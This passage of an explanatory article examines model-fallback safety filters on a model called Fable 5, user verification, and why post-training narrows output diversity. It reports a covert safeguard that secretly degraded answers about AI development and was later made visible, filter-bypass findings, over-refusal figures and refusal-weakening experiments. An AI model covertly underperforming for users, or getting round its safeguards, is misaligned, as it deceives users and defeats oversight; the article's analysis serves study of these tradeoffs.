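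Fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify, because it lowers the cost of a false alarm. If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold rule says to refuse above a 1% probability of harm. Suppose that getting Opus instead of Fable is only a fifth as bad for a harmless user as getting no answer. The threshold for diverting a request then falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 99) ≈ 0.2%

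This assumes that Opus does no harm when it answers a malicious request, which is plausible only if the danger comes from abilities that Opus lacks.

How much users lose depends on the task. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93% with Opus's answers included and 56% with every diverted question counted as a failure. Opus therefore correctly answered diverted questions that made up more than a third of the test, and users asking them would have lost little. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% for those that Opus took over, though the diverted tasks may have been harder.

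### Why the reported fallback rates differed so much

Early data from Anthropic showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. Outside testers found higher fallback rates. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Agents' Last Exam reported about 35%, and Vals AI reported nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

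All of these can be true, because the overall rate is an average weighted by what people ask about:

overall rate = Σ (share of sessions on a topic × fallback rate for that topic)

Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 sessions are about biology or security, and that 95% of those trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of the rest. The total would be 285 + 97 = 382 fallback sessions, or 3.8%. Anthropic could correctly report that about 96% of sessions were unaffected, even though a biologist would trigger the filter almost every day.

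Vals AI's scores show the same effect. Counting diverted questions as failures lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 38 points but lowered the company's overall index by only 0.2 points.

Agentic tasks (long jobs in which the model uses files and tools) may also trigger more fallbacks because they give the filter more to check. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filter's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including search results and files, so they can flag text that the user never typed.

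None of these figures is an over-refusal rate. They count every diverted request, including harmful ones and dual-use ones that Anthropic meant to divert.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard, invisible to users, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. According to the system card passage quoted by Interconnects, Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful. It could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or slightly adjusting the model's weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

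Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about people who build AI tools to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is itself misaligned.

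The day after the launch, Anthropic said that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It didn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a visible block shows people who want to get past the filter where its boundary lies, so the filter needs a wider margin.

A visible safeguard would probably have been better, even with more false positives. A tenfold increase in false positives would have affected only 0.3% of traffic, and those users would have known to rephrase the request, switch models or complain. With a hidden safeguard, anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning has reason to suspect it was weakened on purpose. Over-refusal tests would also have missed the weakened answers, because they look like ordinary ones.

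### A filter that became stricter

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline until July 1. While it was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also increased over-refusal, because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

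The new classifier seems to prevent little harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. By the reasoning behind C_harm, blocking text that is freely available elsewhere achieves little. But the classifier may have helped to end the suspension, and for most users a filter that interrupts some coding sessions is better than no access to the model.

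### The August update

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the harmless uses of biology in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data from the revised rules.
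4. It retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and helps doctors with more clinical tasks. Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.

Anthropic did not publish what share of harmful requests the filter missed before or after the update, so we can't tell whether the update was a Pareto improvement. "Generally" flagging such requests could mean catching 99.9% of them or 95%. Anthropic writes that the boundary moved to allow more and that the classifier got better at subtle distinctions, but not how much each change contributed.

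Suppose the service gets 10,000 biology requests, ten of them harmful. The old filter diverts 9,000, including all ten harmful ones, and the new filter diverts 1,350. If the new filter still catches all ten, about 7,650 people get better answers and nobody is worse off. If it misses one, the developer has accepted one harmful answer in return for about 7,650 fewer false alarms. That is a good trade if the harmful answer contains a recipe for a mild poison, but a terrible one if it helps someone start an epidemic.

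The update also did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. The current rules, which also cover Fable 5.1 and 5.2, still divert a large fraction of dual-use biology requests. After a switch, Opus answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

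To discourage organised attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology filter blocks before Fable has written anything, including those blocked by mistake. The company explains that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. The rate can be low even though the filter stops so much legitimate research, because diverting a dual-use request counts as correct under Anthropic's policy, whoever sent it.

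### Treating users differently

Information about users can separate people who ask the same question in the same words, like the shopkeepers and thieves in the earlier example. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about a toxin, and ten of them are malicious. If a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the system should refuse when the probability of harm is above 0.1%. The probability here is 1%, so the system should refuse everyone, including the 990 people who aren't malicious.

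Now suppose the developer verifies that 400 of the askers are professional researchers. It can answer them and refuse the other 600. This is a Pareto improvement because wrong refusals fall to 590 and there are still no harmful answers.

The check has to be very reliable, though. If one of the ten malicious askers also gets verified, the probability of harm in the verified group is 1 in 401, or 0.25%, and the system should refuse the whole group again. Under these assumptions, verification helps only if fewer than one in 1,000 verified askers are malicious.

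Anthropic and OpenAI both now run schemes of this kind. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams can apply for access to advanced abilities through a separate programme. OpenAI offers institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas of the life sciences after vetting their biosafety, security and plans.

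Information about an account can also justify a stricter rule. OpenAI applies a more cautious boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from them. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a certain security question is an attacker, and a warning sign is 50 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. The sign raises the chance that the person is an attacker from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 21. If the model should refuse when that chance exceeds 1%, it should answer an ordinary account and refuse one that shows the sign.

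About 95% of the people refused this way would still be harmless, as most blocked requests are, because harmful users are rare. A mistake about an account can also affect a person's later conversations, not just a single answer. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it assesses accounts or how a user could challenge the result.

Settings for minors address a different part of the threshold rule, the severity of the harm. A fourteen-year-old who asks for a strict diet plan is usually no more malicious than an adult, but the plan could do much more damage. The developer has to estimate the probability that the user is a child.

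Suppose 50 of 1,000 people who ask for such a plan are minors, and giving it to a minor is 30 times as bad as withholding it from an adult. The model should then give the plan only when the chance that the user is a minor is below 1/31, or about 3%. Without any information about age, that chance is 5% for everyone, so the model should give all 1,000 only general advice. Suppose an age estimate then identifies 700 people as probable adults, seven of whom are minors. If the model gives the plan to those 700, it withholds it from 257 adults instead of 950, but seven minors receive it. The total loss falls from 950 to 257 + 7 × 30 = 467. Asking for proof of age could reduce both errors further, but adults would have to identify themselves to get advice about food.

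### What it costs to know the user

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train new models on it. The records help Anthropic find false positives and attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that checks one exchange at a time would miss. But some organisations can't accept this condition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions.

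Verifying users is slow and sometimes impossible. The export controls of June 12 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone for almost three weeks. At launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers and companies to get access within weeks, but it did not announce the first participants, enrolled in a programme developed with the US government, until late August. Other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus-class models at that point.

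Access is also unequal. OpenAI's life science programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A large drug company can easily meet this condition, but a retired toxicologist or a small laboratory in a poor country may not be able to, however honest their work is. Astra's advanced security abilities went first to a small group of testers.

Verification can even make things worse for the people it leaves out. In the example of 1,000 people who ask about a toxin, if a harmful answer is only 66 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold for refusing is about 1.5%. Without verification, the probability of harm is 1%, so everyone gets an answer. Once the developer can recognise 400 researchers, the remaining 600 people include all ten malicious ones. The probability of harm among them is 1.7%, so the system should refuse them. The total loss falls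 from 660 to 590, which makes the change worthwhile on average, but the 590 harmless people who have no institution to vouch for them lose an answer they used to get.

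## Why post-training narrows the range of answers

A model that answers every harmless request and no harmful one can still lack output diversity, the third aim. A base model might write a poisoning scene in dozens of ways. After post-training, its scenes are often variations on a few typical ones, although many others would be just as acceptable. Researchers call this mode collapse. The training objective, the preferences of the people who compare answers, and the choice of example answers can all contribute to it.

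### What the objective rewards

Reward-based training usually includes a penalty for changing the model too much. Let π_ref be the reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage, and π the model in training. For each prompt, training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r(y) over the model's answers y. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

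KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. β sets the size of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in three steps:

1. Add the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, with a multiplier λ.
2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of each answer and set the result to zero, which gives r(y) − β × (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
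3. Solve for π(y). Everything that doesn't depend on y becomes a constant, which leaves

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

For any two answers a and b, the constant cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The reference model might set the poisoning at a dinner party 60% of the time and in a hospital 40% of the time, so the odds of a dinner party start at 1.5 to 1. If both scenes are acceptable but the dinner party's reward is 0.2 higher, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, when β = 0.1, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when β = 0.02.

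| β | Reward gap | Dinner party | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| Any value | 0 | 60% | 40% |

A small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. For this reason, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that collapse is the correct solution to the problem developers have set, and that a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. A low β, such as their example of 0.001, leaves effectively one answer.

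As the last row of the table shows, equal rewards preserve whatever split exists, so this objective never restores variety. If an earlier training stage cut the hospital scene to 1%, it stays at 1%.

Real training can narrow the range of answers more than the formula predicts, because a model can't represent every distribution. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the model can't represent the ideal mix of valid answers, a small β can push it towards very few of them, even when all earn the same reward. Without the penalty, every split between equally rewarded answers is optimal, so training may not keep the scenes at 60 and 40.

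The reward gap may not reflect a real difference in quality either. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts and compared the ratings with scores from six reward models. The scores correlated less well with human ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since any correlation weakens when the range of quality narrows. But although a reward model that is wrong by 0.2 can still rank a good scene above a terrible one, with β = 0.02 the same error almost eliminates the hospital from the model's answers.

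### Raters prefer familiar text

Human raters may also create reward gaps between equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological research which found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They represent this by splitting the reward into true quality and a bonus for typical text:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

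The base model's probability stands in for typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and common answers become more likely relative to rare ones of the same quality. With α and β both at 0.1, γ is 2, and the 60–40 split between equally good scenes becomes 0.6² to 0.4², or 69–31. If β falls to 0.02, γ rises to 6 and the split becomes 92–8.

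To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. (It can't be compared directly with the 0.1 above, because it depends on HelpSteer's rating scale and on averaging the log-probability over each answer's tokens.)

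Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly organised answer could be both more helpful and more probable than a rambling one with the same facts, so the estimate probably includes some real differences in quality as well as bias. Collecting more ratings won't remove the bias, because the raters share it.

### One reference answer per prompt

Instruction tuning usually comes before preference training, and it can narrow a model's answers without any reward. The standard loss for each example is

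loss = −log π(reference answer)

If the training data contain only one poisoning scene for a prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that scene a probability of 100%, which leaves none for other good scenes. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe two ways fine-tuning reduces variety: the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining.

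The narrowing comes from small datasets with few answers per prompt, not from the loss function alone. If 100 examples share a prompt, and 60 answer it with a dinner party and 40 with a hospital, the loss is lowest when the model also splits its answers 60–40. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised tuning has no inherent bias towards collapse. Depending on the model and dataset, answers can be more varied than the target data, in which case fine-tuning can reduce the variety.

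Formatting may also contribute. Chat models receive requests in a template that marks who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these markers make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even when the sampling settings favour variety.

### How much variety disappears

Kirk and colleagues gave early evidence in 2023 that training on human feedback reduces output diversity. The best-known later study, *Artificial Hivemind*, covered far more models. Each model's answers to a prompt were usually very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

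Schaeffer and colleagues used a fairer baseline, which made the convergence look smaller, but they still found that pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. They also checked the study's most famous claim, that metaphors about time form two clusters, rivers and weavers. In data from 43 of the original models, 90% of answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The remaining variety was spread over many rare comparisons, so the models concentrated on one idea but had not lost all the others.

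The Hivemind study didn't compare models before and after post-training, so it doesn't show how much of this comes from post-training. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list shared pretraining data as one possibility.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B by asking each model 200 factual questions, ten times each, and grouping the answers. The base model's answers to each question formed 9.26 groups on average, and the post-trained model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after it.

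Liu grouped answers by wording, merging those that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. This can miss answers that say the same thing in different words. On a larger set of questions, grouping by wording put all ten answers in one group 40% of the time, while grouping by embeddings did so 79% of the time. Grouping by wording can also make short answers look more alike than they are, and Liu cut every answer off at 40 tokens. When Liu allowed 200 tokens on 50 of the questions, the post-trained model's average rose from 3.02 groups to 8.30. The questions were also factual, so giving the same answer every time was sometimes appropriate.

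The comparison also covers everything Qwen's developers did after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training. Models with public intermediate versions let researchers separate at least the main stages:

| Model and measure | Base model | After supervised tuning | After later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, groups in ten factual answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 8B, groups in ten factual answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
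| Tulu 3 70B, diversity of poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |

The first two rows come from Liu, who attributes the collapse in Zephyr to preference training because the share of questions with only one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount in each stage. The poem figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who measured diversity as 1 minus the average embedding similarity. Supervised tuning removed more than half of the base model's diversity in the poems, and preference training then halved what remained. Tulu's training recipe appears to reduce diversity only slightly on factual questions but greatly on poems, although the model sizes and diversity measures differ.

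NoveltyBench counts distinct ideas, which makes it a fairer measure of diversity on open-ended requests. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) used it to test three models before and after post-training. The number of distinct answers fell from 8.8 to 2.6 for Qwen3-4B, from 8.2 to 5.6 for OLMo-3-7B and from 8.8 to 5.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. When asked ten times to invent a monster for an underground world, the post-trained Qwen produced ten translucent child spirits with names such as Hollow Echo and Hollow Glimmer.

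Some of the lost variety was not useful, because base models often ignore the request. The Qwen base model followed the instructions in only 35% of prompts with checkable requirements, such as a set length, compared with 82% after post-training.

### Asking for several answers

Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied, but the gain is limited. It flattens the model's probabilities at every word, so it also makes nonsense more likely. In Liu's tests, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 only lowered the share of questions with a single group of answers from 62% to 38%.

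Changing the request can work better. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers along with their probabilities, for example five short stories about a bear. The user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text.

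In creative writing, this raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with an ordinary request. On Tulu 3 70B it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
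| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities as well seems to help more with poems and stories. It may be unnecessary for simple lists, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all the answers did about as well or better. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked plainly and 87% when also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 94%.

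The method needs no training and works on closed models. At five stories per request, a writer can get 30 stories in six requests, but someone who wants only one has to generate five and pick one, which takes roughly five times as much text. Asking for five at once also lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Having the model reason first, or spreading the request over several turns, removed that loss in the larger models but required more text or a longer conversation.

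Rewording a request for a single answer takes even less effort. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 15 models, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. That version more than tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The labelling model could also no longer assign a clear idea to around 40% of the answers, so the rewording may mostly have produced stranger sentences. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were good.

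### Changing the reward or the loss

Developers can also correct the training objective. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by adding to the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. From the formula for two answers, the probabilities are equal when

r(b) = r(a) + β × log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b))

With β = 0.1 and equal rewards, the hospital scene needs a bonus of 0.1 × log(60/40), or about 0.04, to become as common as the dinner party. Training already uses the reference model's probabilities for the penalty, so the bonus should add little computation. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, the developer has to decide which answers are good enough for the bonus, and training is designed to disregard differences in quality among those answers.

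*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Good outcomes then receive larger rewards while they are rare, and training no longer needs a penalty to prevent collapse.

For supervised tuning, Klypa and Cherednichenko combine two changes to the loss. One is adapted from focal loss, a computer vision method, and gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. In the basic form of focal loss, the weight is (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the correct token and γ is here a setting the developer chooses. With γ = 2, a token predicted at 90% gets a weight of 0.01 and one predicted at 10% gets 0.81, so rare patterns have more influence.

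The other change calculates the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, an 80–20 split counts as 94–6. The loss is then low even while the model still gives the alternatives a fair amount of probability, so training takes less of it away. Klypa and Cherednichenko report more diverse answers of similar quality across several models. The method needs no extra sampling, but it gives the developer two more settings to tune.

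A third approach is to train a model on the full distribution of human answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each with answers from 100 people. Asked what people read besides books, for example, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Jo trained a small Llama model to match these shares. On unseen questions, the gap between the model's answers and people's fell by 0.07 but stayed large, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The model also lost its ability to write creatively, perhaps because it had learned to give game-show answers. Training a model to match human variety on one kind of question can evidently reduce variety in other tasks where users want it.

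### Recovering answers from the base model

Training on the model's own outputs can hardly bring back an answer that the model has almost stopped producing. In the example with β = 0.02, the hospital scene would appear in about one of every 33,000 samples. The base model still produces the scene often, but its answers may be badly written, off topic or unsafe.

Samuel and colleagues use the base model for ideas and the post-trained model for style. Their method, ReDiPO, has five steps:

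1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the post-trained model.
2. Have the post-trained model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style while keeping the subject.
3. Remove unsafe answers and those with a low score for following the instructions.
4. Pair answers with similar scores, and mark as preferred the one that differs more from its closest match among the other answers.
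5. Train the post-trained model on these preferences with direct preference optimisation.

Because the paired answers are about equally good, training on the preference mostly makes the model's answers more varied. Preference training usually does the opposite, because it tends to favor the more typical answer.

| Model | Distinct answers, before → after | Conversation quality (1–10), before → after | Instructions followed, before → after |
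|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.56 → 6.00 | 7.45 → 7.04 | 81.7% → 81.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.57 → 7.43 | 6.92 → 6.96 | 82.3% → 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 → 7.42 | 6.48 → 6.59 | 74.3% → 68.4% |

The number of distinct answers rose by 134%, 33% and 44%, and most of the other changes are within the margin of error. Llama's six-point drop in following instructions may be an exception, since it is about one and a half times the margin on each score. OLMo gave only 5.76 distinct answers when Samuel and colleagues paired its answers at random instead, so the choice of pairs matters more than the extra training.

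Samuel and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that build a preference for variety into training. DivPO, which picks unusual answers from those with high scores, either left the number of distinct answers unchanged or reduced it by up to 6%. It chose among existing candidates, without using rewritten base-model answers. DDPO, which gives more weight to examples whose preferred answer is unusual, produced more variety than ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B (6.8 distinct answers against 5.9 on the same prompts). But the DDPO model followed only 57% of instructions, compared with 82% for ReDiPO. Samuel and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and the methods' inventors might have tuned them better.

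ReDiPO requires no extra computation per answer after training, but preparing the data takes more work. For 5,535 prompts, with 32 samples and 16 rewrites each, the models generate about 266,000 texts, which other models then score. Training at this size takes no more than about five hours per run on one graphics processor. The rewriting sometimes loses the original idea. In a small human check on Qwen, 30% of rewrites did not even partly keep the subject. The method also requires access to the base model, which developers of closed models have but their customers usually don't.

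## Whether safety and diversity conflict

Safety training is only one part of post-training, and the causes of mode collapse described so far have little to do with harm. Reward gaps between good answers, single reference answers and raters' preference for familiar text would narrow a model's output even if nobody asked it for anything dangerous. Researchers still often blame safety training for the lost variety, and some also worry that a model with more varied answers will produce more harmful ones.

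### The claim that safety rewards convergence

Dhingra argues that safety and creative work require opposite behaviour from a model. A safe model should refuse to explain how to build a weapon whether the user asks plainly, in another language or as part of a role play, so safety training rewards the same behaviour every time. Someone who is brainstorming, however, wants varied responses. Because training for one aim changes everything the model produces, Dhingra expects safety training to make responses more uniform even in tasks where variety is useful.

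Rios-Sialer (2026) argues similarly, in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, that developers deliberately homogenise a model's behaviour towards what they consider safe and, often unknowingly, homogenise much else. This loss of diversity doesn't guarantee safety, since fine-tuning an aligned model on one narrow harmful task can make it malicious more broadly. Rios-Sialer adds that researchers have neglected how to make a model safe without homogenising its other behaviour.

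Neither paper compares models with and without safety training. Dhingra writes that the loss of variety is "widely attributed" to procedures driven by safety objectives, and cites Kirk and colleagues among others. But Kirk and colleagues trained their models to summarise text and follow general instructions, not to refuse harmful requests.

Another flaw in the argument is that consistent rules don't require similar answers. In one of Dhingra's own examples, someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should leave out dangerous doses, but the answers can still cover a wide range of medicines and therapies.

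### Narrowing without safety training

Ordinary instruction tuning can make the answers of a model with almost no safeguards much less varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned four such models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and sampled ten answers to each of 129 short requests. They measured shared wording with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the answers share more phrases.

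| Model | Shared wording before | Shared wording after | Malicious requests not refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 86% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 97% |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 44.5 | 95% |

The overlap more than tripled in these four models even though they would still answer nearly anything, so safety training can't have been the main cause of their lost variety. It could still add to the loss in models that receive it. Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a judge model rated the answers higher after tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also cites research in which preference-tuned models kept more variety than others among high-quality answers.

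### One model, several training methods

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured wrongful refusals, harmful answers and diversity in the same set of models. They began with LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, after supervised tuning on ordinary instructions. They then trained four versions of it on roughly equal amounts of general preference data and safety data:

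- PPO is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.
- DPO is direct preference optimisation.
- KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not comparisons.
- ORPO combines preference training with supervised tuning and has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

They also tested best-of-16, which leaves the tuned model unchanged, samples 16 answers and returns the one that PPO's reward model scores highest.

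Llama 3.1 70B judged the replies, and its safety judgements matched those of human experts 98.4% of the time. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and calculated three scores, based on the distance between embeddings, a model's estimates of whether one answer logically follows from another, and the n-gram count corrected for length. Higher scores mean more variety.

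The figures below are simple averages over three sets of harmful requests and three sets of ordinary instructions, at a temperature of 1:

| Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Embedding diversity | Entailment diversity | N-gram diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.252 | 0.695 | 0.743 |
| Best-of-16 | 42.4% | 1.1% | – | – | – |
| ORPO | 32.0% | 1.2% | 0.260 | 0.709 | 0.776 |
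| KTO | 22.3% | 0.5% | 0.204 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| PPO | 8.4% | 2.5% | 0.258 | 0.720 | 0.751 |
| DPO | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.232 | 0.698 | 0.758 |

Safer methods did not consistently produce less varied answers. PPO cut harmful compliance from 56% to 8%, and its answers were at least as varied as before on all three measures. DPO, the safest method, lost 8% of its embedding diversity, while KTO lost 19% and complied with more than four times as many harmful requests as DPO.

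The two measures give the most conflicting results for KTO. On one test set, its embedding diversity fell from 0.288 to 0.195 while its n-gram diversity rose from 0.764 to 0.805. Its answers may have expressed fewer ideas in more varied words. They were also less concise, and longer answers to the same question can have similar embeddings because they make the same points.

A combined score hides this disagreement. Janiak and colleagues describe their overall diversity score as the average of all three measures, but the published values match the average of only the embedding and n-gram scores. On the main test set, the combined score is 0.459 for KTO and 0.469 for supervised tuning, so a large drop in one measure barely changes the combined score.

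PPO's good result doesn't extend to every task either. When the models summarised Reddit posts, embedding diversity fell from 0.370 to 0.340 with PPO, the largest drop of the four methods.

The harmless prompts were ordinary, so the over-refusal rates don't measure whether the safer models became worse at handling harmless requests that look alarming. PPO's average is high mainly because it refused 5.2% of the prompts in one test set. The researchers had already limited how far PPO could move the model from its starting point, because wrongful refusals rose steeply beyond a certain distance.

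The comparison's main weakness is that all four preference-trained models learned from safety data. The results show that the choice of method matters, but they can't isolate the effect of the safety data. That would require training another model with each method, without those data.

### What happened when refusals were weakened

Another test starts with a safety-trained model and weakens its refusals. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, a study of whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. They used a survey of 1,206 people taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave each model a person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then had it predict the person's answers to 14 others.

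The researchers divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated population is as varied as the real one, and a lower ratio means that the simulated people are too alike.

| Model | Spread, original | Spread, refusals weakened | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 51.3% | 45.2% |
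| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 45.4% |

Only gpt-oss gave more varied answers when its refusals were weakened, while the spread of Gemma's answers fell by a third. Ku and colleagues conclude that alignment had limited the variety of gpt-oss's answers but helped maintain Gemma's, and they advise checking each model separately. These results suggest that safety training doesn't always narrow a model's output.

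The evidence is much weaker on how large the effect usually is. The ratio measures differences between simulated people, not between repeated answers to one prompt, so a model that always gave the same answer for the same person could still score 1. More spread can also mean more mistakes, and gpt-oss became six points less accurate as its answers spread out. A random forest, a statistical method with no safety training, had a ratio of 0.72, so some narrowing comes from the task itself. Weakening a model's refusals also doesn't recreate the model its developer would have had without safety training.

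### Whether variety makes harmful answers more likely

Suppose each answer to a prompt has a probability ρ of being harmful. If N answers are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − ρ)^N, so the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N

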